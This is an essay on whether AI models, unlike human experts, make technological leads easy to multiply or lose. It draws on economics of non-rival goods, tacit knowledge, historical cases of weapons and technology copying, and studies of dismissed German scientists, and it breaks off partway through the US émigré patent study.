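# Human Talent That Cannot Be Copied, AI Models That Can: What This Means for Technological Advantage

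## What does it mean that talent cannot be copied and a model can?

A company or country has a technological advantage when it can make or do something that its competitors cannot yet match. Its lead is how long it has that ability before they do. A lead depends partly on equipment, which competitors can often buy, and partly on expertise, meaning what particular people have learned to do. Expertise is harder to get because a competitor has to persuade those people to move or spend years training its own.

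Artificial intelligence (AI) may change this. AI developers build models, computer programs that learn from large amounts of data and can then write code, solve mathematical problems or summarise a document. Employers used to need trained people for some of this work. But a model is a set of files, and whoever has the files can copy them. If a company could copy its best engineers in the same way, it could put them on every project at once. A competitor that obtained one copy could do the same.

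### Skills and designs

This comparison rests on a distinction that the economist Paul Romer used to explain economic growth in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). He borrowed its two terms from the study of public finance. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, as with a seat on a train, and non-rival if one person's use doesn't limit another's. A recipe is non-rival because a thousand households can cook from it on the same evening.

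Romer's examples were the ability to add and the design for a new product. Someone who can add cannot be in two places at once or work on many sums at the same time, and teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. The skill is tied to one person's body and is lost when that person dies. A design is not tied to a person in this way, though it must still be stored on something physical, such as a sheet of paper or a computer disk. Romer thought this made little difference, because his argument requires only that another copy cost next to nothing compared with working out the design, and it does.

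The difference shows up in what a firm has to pay for when it grows. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive (the example dates from 1990), then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need a second design. Write A for the firm's designs, X for its rival inputs and F(A, X) for its output. Multiplying the rival inputs by some number λ multiplies output by the same number:

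F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

If the firm also puts twice the engineering hours into the design, and gets a better drive for them, output more than doubles. In general, for λ greater than 1:

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X)

In Romer's example, the better drive holds 30 megabytes, so two factories produce three times the original amount of storage. The skills of the firm's staff, like the factories, are rival inputs. In Romer's terms, the claim about AI is that some of what skilled people can do is moving from X, the rival inputs, to A, the nonrival ones.

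Excludability, an owner's ability to keep other people from using a good, is separate from rivalry. A car is easy to guard, but protecting a non-rival good takes law or technology. Romer gives the example of computer code, which encryption or a ban on copying can protect. Such protection can fail. In *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (1990), Romer collected cases from newspapers, including one about a firm that had used illicitly acquired drawings and metallurgical formulas to make replacement blades for General Electric's turbines. General Electric, which claimed to have invested more than $200 million in the design, still had its drawings and could still make the blades, but it was no longer the only company that could.

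### Why skill stays in people

Expertise is hard to copy, even though experts can write books and books are easy to copy. Romer returned to this problem in *Human Capital and Knowledge*, a post he wrote 25 years after the growth paper. His example is a carpenter who knows how to construct a right angle from a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. That knowledge is stored as neural connections in the carpenter's brain, and Romer remarks that nobody can extract it against the carpenter's will, short of torture. The carpenter may choose to write it down, and readers may then become better carpenters, but the writing and the learning both take effort. Sometimes the writing fails. Early AI researchers tried to build expert systems, programs meant to contain everything a specialist knew, and found that making the specialist's skill explicit was far harder than they had imagined.

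Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing and pass on in person, and that written instructions do not fully capture. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance even though she may have no idea how she does it, or an entirely wrong idea. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) finds the same thing in professional work. Medical students can read about the symptoms of a disease, but the reading is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist needs many years of practice to become expert at classifying insects. Polanyi accepted that people can teach such skills, but argued that a teacher's instructions never fully describe the performance, so a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say.

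### What a model holds

A model's weights are the nearest thing it has to the carpenter's neural connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in an artificial neural network, a type of program that loosely imitates the brain. In a phone app that identifies flowers from photographs, the weights determine how much a jagged leaf counts for one species and against another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes weights in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* as numbers that "encode the system's knowledge". Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

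Training produces the weights. Training the flower app means going through many photographs that people have labelled and adjusting the weights a little whenever the app gets one wrong. A general-purpose model is trained on a similar principle but at a much larger scale. Bengio and colleagues report that the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

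Inference is the use of the finished model. For example, a chatbot performs inference when it draws on what it has learned about geography, transport and food to plan someone's holiday. Each running copy of a model is called an instance, and any number of instances can run from the same set of weights.

Both training and inference use compute, which is processing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips. Romer's idealisation needs some care here. A model's weights are non-rival, but chips are as rival as factories, because an hour of chip time used for one job is unavailable for any other. Copying a model therefore costs very little, but running the copies can cost a great deal.

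Some developers keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models only over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them offline on a powerful enough computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, whether or not its weights are public.

Training may also avoid the problem that defeated the expert systems. The models that Bengio and colleagues describe learn from examples rather than hand-written instructions, so no specialist has to put a skill into words. The traces a skill has left in things people have written, drawn or recorded may be enough. It is an open question how much of an expert's tacit knowledge leaves such traces, and bedside diagnosis is probably a harder case than computer code.

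Economists have started to fit AI models into Romer's scheme. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as a form of capital that has a substantial fixed cost to develop and a low cost to replicate, which is very close to how Romer described a design. But an engineer still has to read a design, while a model does some of the engineer's work itself. For that reason, *Train once, deploy many*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, contrasts AI systems, which can benefit from both innovation and replication, with humans, who benefit only from innovation.

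### The argument

The reasoning about technological advantage then goes like this:

1. Expertise in a technology lives in people, and much of it is tacit.
2. People are slow to train, and each of them can be in only one place at a time.
3. So rivals who wanted the expertise had to attract the people who had it, or repeat the experience that had formed them.
4. A trained model stores some expertise in a file.
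5. Files copy quickly and exactly.
6. So whoever holds the model can multiply a lead that rests on expertise, and can lose that lead to a rival who obtains a copy.

Premise 3 is a historical claim, and historians and sociologists have tested parts of it by studying tacit knowledge in particular technologies. Premise 4 depends on how good models are, and so on how much "some" covers. If a model holds a tenth of what an expert knows, its owner can multiply only that tenth, and a thief can take only that tenth. The conclusion covers only leads that rest on expertise. A company that is ahead because it owns the most chips keeps its lead in chips even if someone copies its model files.

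The conclusion also contains two opposing predictions, that copying a model can widen a company's lead and that it can erase it. Imagine a chipmaker with forty engineers who know how to make a difficult process work, and a competitor with none. The chipmaker trains a model that learns most of what the forty know. If it keeps the weights to itself, it can run the equivalent of four thousand such engineers while the competitor still has none, and its lead grows. If the competitor steals the weights, both companies can run as many instances as their compute allows, and the difference in expertise disappears. If the chipmaker publishes the weights, every other firm in the industry gains the same expertise. The model is the same in all three cases, and only who has a copy changes. That is a matter of excludability, so it depends on law, security and the owner's own choices.

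If the competitor had instead hired away twenty of the forty engineers, the chipmaker would have known about it and had only twenty left. Copying a file leaves the original in place and may leave no trace. A company can also win an engineer back with a better offer, but it can never be sure it has recovered every copy of a file. Developers can also reach a similar result more slowly, for example through distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the same abilities.

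Even a perfect copy of a model does not make the two companies equal, because copying the weights does not copy the other things a company needs to profit from the model. Economists call these complementary assets. They include chips and energy to run the model, data, customers, factories, and staff who know what to do with the results.

### Two versions of the argument

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is one of the best-known statements of the case for multiplication. It starts from the observation that hiring and training hold firms back. Patel then asks what would happen if Google had a million AI equivalents of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Copying such an AI would avoid Polanyi's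 difficulty completely, because each copy would start with the same weights and nobody would have to explain to it what the original knows.

Patel goes further than individuals. A firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, which would justify giving each of them a depth of expertise that no employer could afford to give one person. It could copy a whole team whose members were known to work well together and set it to a thousand projects. It could even replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive. Human firms can do none of this, and Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on the reason: corporations consist of people, so a successful one cannot replicate itself. In Patel's automated firm the remaining limit is compute. (He also expects intellectual property to gain in value.)

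L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that talent is currently surprisingly hard to buy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can. Rudolf's reasons are that talent is scarce, that talented people often care about something other than pay, and that a rich buyer without talent in the field struggles to recognise it in others. Rudolf's example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which SpaceX has dominated even though Blue Origin started two years earlier and had far better funding for most of its history.

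Talent that can be copied is no longer scarce. Investors now chase individual star researchers, but according to the revised version in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, an AI as good as a star researcher would be available to "everyone with enough money to burn on GPUs", the chips that run AI models. Competition among the copies would also lower the price of talent. Rudolf concludes that people and companies who already hold capital when such AI arrives would have a permanent advantage, because newcomers could no longer beat them by being better at the work.

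The two essays agree that talent will be easy to copy but differ over who will have the copies. Patel mostly considers a single firm that has the talent and multiplies it. In Rudolf's account, every wealthy buyer can get the same talent, so it no longer sets any of them apart, and the advantage moves to whatever they cannot copy. Both describe future AI that can do nearly all human work. Patel says the essay is not a forecast of the next model and gives it only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work. Rudolf assumes AI that does most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. Neither essay shows that a model with narrower skills would have the same effects, though the six-step argument applies to such a model within its expertise.

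The opposing view is that the people who can build the next model remain scarce, so a rival with a copy of today's model has only matched what the leader's researchers are already improving on. On this view, running more copies does not make up for lacking those people either. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI systems doing research would compete with experiments for the same compute and would be worth running only if their ideas were better than the best human researcher's.

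## Did scarce know-how protect technological leads in the past?

The argument's third premise was that rivals who wanted a leader's expertise had to attract the people who had it or repeat their experience. If so, a rival with the leader's documents, or even a sample of the finished product, should still have struggled to copy the product. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have studied several such rivals, from university laboratories to the Soviet Union.

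### Building a laser from the journals

The British sociologist Harry Collins, in *The TEA Set* (1974), followed the spread of the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas in a single arc, which is no use for a laser. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with pulses too short for an arc to form. It had the laser running in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

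In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the news came out, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had sent people to work there. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

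Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows a line between a capacitor and the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. The capacitor is big and heavy, so a builder working from the diagram would put it on the bench. The wire would then be too long and have too much inductance (a tendency to resist sudden changes in current), and the laser would not fire. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor raised close to the electrode.

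The people who had built the laser often did not know which details mattered either. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. Another laboratory tried to machine them that precisely and found it impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

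They did not have that conversation because they saw each other as competitors, which complicates the result. The articles left out some knowledge because nobody could put it into words, and some because people preferred to keep it to themselves. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work and never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins also warned that his field was unusually likely to support his thesis because it was new, and few scientists had picked up the relevant skills during their training. By the time he wrote, one journal had printed an article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American group was trying to build a laser from it after telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Firms had also begun to sell the laser, and one British laboratory that had failed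 to build its own bought one.

The difficulty of the craft therefore delayed these laboratories by months rather than years, and official secrecy probably gained the Canadians more time. Other skills have taken much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of how little energy vibrating sapphire loses. Western laboratories first repeated it in 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

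### Copying the atomic bomb

Some governments have wanted nuclear weapons more than any British university needed a TEA laser. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that even these weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", contrary to the common view that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. The physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but if the designers died without training successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost. A state that wanted the bomb again would have to do something closer to reinventing it than to copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that even a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of the knowledge to disappear.

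The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. These laboratories had put more of their knowledge into explicit form than anyone else, in simulation programs of up to a million lines. Yet the designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists' newspaper summary of their work. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), adds that an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become one, and that designers were often happy if a test came within 25 percent of their prediction.

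The rest of the evidence comes from states that tried to copy the bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would test in July and drop on Nagasaki in August. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it. They included some of the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that Fuchs's information left some design problems unsolved and that Soviet engineers had to develop the necessary skills for themselves.

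The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to build an entire industry to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. That might have taken four years even if Fuchs had brought the whole Los Alamos design team with him.

Britain also tried to copy the American bomb. Several British scientists, and Fuchs, had worked on the original before a 1946 law cut off the exchange. Britain still took longer than the original project had, and it ended up with a different design, partly because its engineers feared that their weapon might arm itself. Having a few people who knew parts of the work was evidently not enough. Pakistan may have had an even better start. Dennis writes that, if press reports are right, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. This help seems to have made very little difference to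 how fast Pakistan developed its own weapon, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one.

The missing knowledge can be trivial once someone has found it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers had everything they needed to build uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines tore themselves apart because technicians were assembling them with bare hands. A drop of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor that turns 60,000 times a minute or more, so the technicians needed to wear fabric gloves. The engineers worked this out themselves, after losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. Carrigan also found that successful nuclear states have rarely hired foreign experts for any significant part of the work. They have usually sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home, roughly as the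 laser laboratories did on a smaller scale.

Some evidence suggests that designing a bomb takes less experience than all this implies. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a trio who worked on a design part-time for three years and submitted it in 1967. A weapons designer at Livermore eventually told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". But they never had to produce plutonium, machine it or assemble a weapon, and those jobs require their own tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they think South Africa to some extent did.

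Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. A determined state with enough resources will still succeed, as North Korea did. Later states also know from the start that a nuclear weapon can be built, which the Americans did not.

He also points out that what counts as tacit changes over time, which matters for any lead based on skill. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. In the 1930s, a physicist who wanted a cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) was well advised to hire someone from the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, but a company can now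 buy an accelerator for industrial use. Once manufacturers have built a skill into equipment, a rival no longer has to learn it.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

A leader can stay ahead of this process by moving on to something harder. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that this has happened with weapons. They accept that around 1900 a latecomer could skip the leader's research costs, avoid its mistakes, and spend the savings on catching up. But they argue that this "advantage of backwardness", an idea they trace to Alexander Gerschenkron, no longer applies to the most advanced weapons, even with the internet and computer hacking to help.

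Their explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now. As components are added, the number of ways they can interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of components. If any two could clash, an aircraft with 300 components would have about 45,000 pairs to check, and one with 300,000 would have about 45 billion. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

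One result is that an imitator needs far more before it can begin. The Gillis use the term absorptive capacity for the laboratories, test sites, machine tools, trained workers and past experience that let a country use what it learns from others. During the First World War, civilian industry supplied most of this. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on it. By the Cold War, civilian industry was no longer enough. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

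The knowledge has also become harder to obtain, because more of it is tacit and no single person has much of it. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, a stealth aircraft from the 1970s and 1980s, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. An engineer who defected from the F-35 project could take only a small fraction of the knowledge with them.

To test the theory, the Gillis compare two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Britain had five decades of experience to draw on, while Germany had been building modern warships for just over one decade. The German navy also set itself back by ignoring intelligence about the new design and halting research on turbines and long-range guns, because its chief, Admiral Tirpitz, worried that better ships would cost too much. Germany still matched the *Dreadnought*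 within three to five years. Its steel industry produced six-inch armour that was about as effective as eight-inch British armour, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shots hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British shots.

China had far more help in trying to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers gained access to about fifty terabytes of data on Pentagon servers, including blueprints of American stealth fighters. China had also obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it bought engines, radars and production licences from abroad. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began. The Gillis judge it clearly inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear are easier to detect, and its intended engine was not ready, even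 though China had spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Some J-20s were still flying with Russian engines in late 2018.

Copying had not saved much money either. The Gillis cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. That is a saving of 16 to 30 percent, rather than the 14 to 20 percent they state, and even 30 percent is not a large discount on an aircraft that performs less well.

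Other specialists had expected theft to work better. Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology might become more "lootable" as armed forces came to rely on commercial products. The Gillis' main evidence against this expectation is China, since no country has used computer espionage more. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' article in the same journal, in an exchange titled *Correspondence* (2019).

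Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, questioned the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required new research, so perhaps Germany had the easier job. Farley thought precision-guided munitions were a better modern parallel. They also recombine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them more effectively than stealth.

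The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They agreed that some kinds of innovation are harder to copy than others at any given time, but said that their theory is about change over 150 years and that the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day. They also doubted that Farley's distinction separates the two cases, since several of the *Dreadnought*'s components were very new, while the F-22 refined technologies that earlier American aircraft already had. In the second part of their reply, they noted that a Soviet physicist had published the scientific explanation of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, so the basic science of stealth had been available to everyone for decades.

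This answers the question of labels better than the question of munitions. If China could copy guided weapons fairly well, the difficulty of copying depends heavily on the weapon, and the F-22 is close to the hardest case. Comparing two cases a century apart also cannot separate the effect of complexity from everything else that changed. The evidence on the J-20 stops in early 2019 and relies partly on anonymous sources, so it can show a delay of about two decades but not a permanent barrier. The Gillis do not claim a permanent barrier, only that a rising power can no longer catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time.

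Later assessments are similarly mixed. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quotes the Pentagon's judgement that China is at or near the frontier in "numerous advanced technologies", but still lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology as a limit on China's strategy. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, attributes improvements in the quality of Chinese manufacturing to a transfer of skills and names foreign investment as the largest source of technology. That would fit what Collins saw with lasers if foreign firms trained their employees.

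### What East German spies were worth

Stolen information might help ordinary industry even if the thief never fully catches up, because a factory nearly as good as its competitor's can be very useful, whereas a fighter nearly as good as the F-22 may still lose to it. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured how much East Germany gained from stolen information between 1970 and 1989.

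The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of everything its foreign informants sent in. Each of its 189,725 entries gives the date of receipt, the source's code name and some keywords, according to *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a research summary in BSE Focus. Economists used the keywords to match the entries to industries. The spies focused most on office equipment, computers and electronics. The economists then compared the information each industry received with its total factor productivity, which measures how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage worked, the productivity gap between East and West Germany should have narrowed more in industries that received more information relative to their output. The economists also controlled for other things that raise productivity, such as research spending and international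 trade.

Espionage did work. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if an East German industry had reached half the productivity of its Western counterpart, it would have reached only about 43 percent without espionage.

Most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information, and the gains were particularly large in industries already close to the West German frontier. Absorptive capacity would predict the second finding, because a factory that already makes something similar has the machines and experienced staff to use a stolen drawing, while one that is far behind may not.

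The result counts against a strict reading of the third premise, because East German industries gained a good deal from Western expertise without employing the Western engineers who had it. But it may not generalise far. Trade embargoes stopped East Germany from buying many things that a company elsewhere could have ordered, which probably made spying more valuable. Its planned economy also let the state pass stolen documents straight to the factories that needed them. The government may also have helped its favourite industries in ways that the controls did not capture. And espionage on this scale still did not bring East Germany level with the West.

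### Know-how and the other barriers

Most of these rivals were short of several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to know-how. Dennis lists some of what a state needs to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A shortage of any of these can delay a programme. In August 1945 the United States had the best weapons designers in the world, but after a year of operation its uranium plants had produced only enough for the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A second uranium bomb would not have been ready until January 1946. Iraq later relied on the same type of machine that the Americans had used for part of their uranium enrichment, and Dennis doubts that it could ever have built many weapons that way. Most efforts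 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore focused on materials and equipment.

The clearest evidence about know-how comes from cases in which a country tried to repeat its own work, because it already had the money, the industry and legal access to the documents. When the United States opened Livermore as its second weapons laboratory in 1952, the new designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing, and the Livermore team tried to pull the tower down with a jeep while observers from Los Alamos took notes. (The designers had deliberately chosen new materials and a different kind of weapon, so this was not a pure test of copying.)

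A better test is Fogbank, the code name of a material that the United States made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s and later needed again. By then almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and there were few records. Gilli and Gilli report that remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million. This is close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi meant by uninvention, though for a single material, and the eventual success supports their qualification. Gilli and Gilli also cite the F-22 aircraft. The United States stopped producing it in 2011, and a study that the Air Force commissioned in 2017 estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion. Some of that would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers rather than on relearning skills.

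So the third premise holds only in a weaker form. Rivals could often get around a lack of experts, but doing so usually took extra time, money and failed attempts. The delay ranged from a few weeks for Iran's centrifuge assemblers to about two decades for China's stealth fighter, and the longest delays came where rivals also lacked machines or materials. Germany already had shipyards, steelworks and skilled workers in 1906 and needed only a few years to catch up with Britain. If the Soviet Union could have copied the skills of the Los Alamos designers as easily as it obtained their drawings, it would have avoided much trial and error, but it would still have had to build the plutonium plants.

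## How slowly do clusters of experts form, and can they be moved?

A rival that cannot learn a skill from stolen documents can still try to get the people who have it. Their value is hard to measure because good scientists can usually choose where they work, and they tend to pick places that are already doing well. A department that attracts a star scientist and then does well might have done so anyway. Some economists have avoided this problem by studying scientists who were forced to move.

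### What German universities lost

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews (anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent) and political opponents from the civil service, which included most German professors. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) reports that by the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 13.6 percent of their physicists, 13.1 percent of their chemists and 18.3 percent of their mathematicians. Many were among the best in their fields. The dismissed physicists' papers received 39 percent of the citations to work that German physicists had published in leading journals in the years before 1933. For mathematicians, the share was 47 percent.

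The dismissals fell very unevenly across departments. Göttingen, one of the leading universities of the time, lost nine of its 21 physicists and ten of its 17 mathematicians, but none of its 17 chemists. Seventeen of Germany's 33 physics departments lost nobody. Economists can therefore compare departments that lost scientists with those that did not. If both groups were on similar paths until 1933 and only the first then fell behind, the dismissals are the most likely cause.

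Allied bombing during the war also destroyed university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the losses of scientists and buildings to compare how much each contributed to research. Losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings and facilities cut it by 0.05.

A standard deviation here measures how much departments differ from one another. If the output of a hundred departments followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would take a department from about 50th place to 58th, while a fall of 0.05 would take it only to 52nd. These ranks are only a rough guide, because real research output is more lopsided, with a few departments far ahead of the rest. Ten percent of a department was very few people. The 33 universities had 287 physicists, or about nine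 each, so an average physics department that lost one physicist lost more than a tenth of its staff.

The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later. Losing a star did much more damage than losing an ordinary scientist, which Waldinger explains by the ability of stars to attract other successful scientists. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, also attribute the lasting decline to a fall in the quality of these departments' new hires. A department that lost a star in 1933 therefore made a weaker appointment a few years later, and that person presumably did less to attract the next candidate.

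Some of the delay was bureaucratic. Universities had officially retired the dismissed professors, and the German states did not want to pay a pension and a new salary for the same chair. The physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister in November 1934 that 17 of the country's 100 physics chairs were empty, when two or three would have been normal. Slow hiring accounts for a few bad years, but it hardly explains why the effects lasted for decades.

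The comparison with buildings may be less reliable today, because physics now depends much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. Ukraine has lost both scientists and buildings since the Russian invasion. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists were producing about 10 percent fewer papers. The war had damaged 22 percent of the top universities, and about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. If Ukraine follows the German pattern, the buildings will be easier to replace than the scientists.

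### The colleagues who stayed

People often assume that clusters of experts work by spillover, meaning that a good physicist also improves the physicists down the corridor by discussing their ideas, commenting on their drafts or setting a pace they try to match. The dismissals make this testable. If spillovers were important, the scientists who stayed at Göttingen should have published less after 1933, relative to scientists at universities that dismissed nobody.

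Waldinger followed each remaining scientist's papers in leading journals up to 1938 and found no sign that losing good colleagues, or many colleagues, made anyone less productive. This held for scientists under and over fifty, and for narrower groups such as experimental physicists. *Peer effects in science* (2011), the published version of the study, reports that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers.

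A result of "no effect" can mean that the data are too noisy to show one, so Waldinger also calculated how large an effect the data could not rule out. If an average physics department lost an average Nobel laureate, then with 95 percent confidence, the remaining physicists would each have published at most 0.0017 fewer papers a year, from an average of about 0.5. In chemistry the limit is 0.05 papers, from an average of 1.7. The mathematics estimate is less precise. Losing one of the country's top twenty mathematicians could have reduced each colleague's output by 0.054 papers a year, about a sixth of the average of 0.33.

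The physics figure is less precise than it looks. *Zeitschrift für Physik* was one of the main outlets for German physicists, but Waldinger left it out because his database had none of its articles after 1927. If physicists at Göttingen began to publish less in that journal, the study would not have detected the decline. The results for chemistry and mathematics, which do not have this problem, support the same conclusion.

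Waldinger suggests two reasons for the result. The scientists in the study were already established, and may have needed their colleagues less than beginners did. They could also discuss problems with experts who worked elsewhere, because they wrote to each other constantly and met at conferences and lectures. When Niels Bohr lectured at Göttingen for two weeks in 1922, experts in quantum theory came from all over Europe.

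By contrast, scientists who had recently written papers with a dismissed colleague of average quality became less productive, by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Most of these pairs worked at different universities. The remaining scientists' output fell even when papers written with the dismissed colleague were excluded, so the decline was not limited to joint work. These figures appear in the 2009 version of the study but not in the abstract of the published one, and the chemists may already have been publishing slightly less before 1933. Still, Waldinger cites a similar result from Azoulay and colleagues, who found that life scientists became 5 to 10 percent less productive after a prolific co-author died.

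Students seem to have suffered too. Moser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Waldinger in which doctoral students did worse after their departments lost professors. All of this fits Collins's finding that the laser builders learned from people they had visited or worked beside, and it suggests that merely having offices near each other was not enough.

So recruitment and training, rather than spillover between neighbours, probably held these clusters together. Good departments attracted good scientists, who attracted others and taught the students who later filled the jobs. Universities themselves also mattered. Waldinger found that some were better places to do research than others, perhaps because of their laboratories, seminars or students. Clusters that grow by recruitment grow slowly, because they have to wait for posts to fall vacant and for students to mature. But their established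 members can apparently do much the same work without their old neighbours, which should make them valuable to anyone who can persuade them to move.

### What the United States gained

More than 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had reached the United States by 1944, including about 2,400 academics. The best known are physicists such as Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who were central to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the war. Their contribution is especially hard to measure because much of their work was secret and little of it led to patents. Moser and colleagues therefore studied chemists, who patent a great deal.

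The economists began with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 of whom lost their posts between 1933 and 1941. Only 26 of the 93 went to work in the United States, and another 26 went to Britain. The economists then identified the 166 categories of invention, such as electrolysis, in which any of the 535 had an American patent. In 60 of these categories, at least one patent belonged to an émigré to the United States. In the other 106, which served as the comparison, the patents held by the 535 all belonged to chemists who had not emigrated to the United States. The economists counted patents by American inventors in every category, excluding the émigrés' own.

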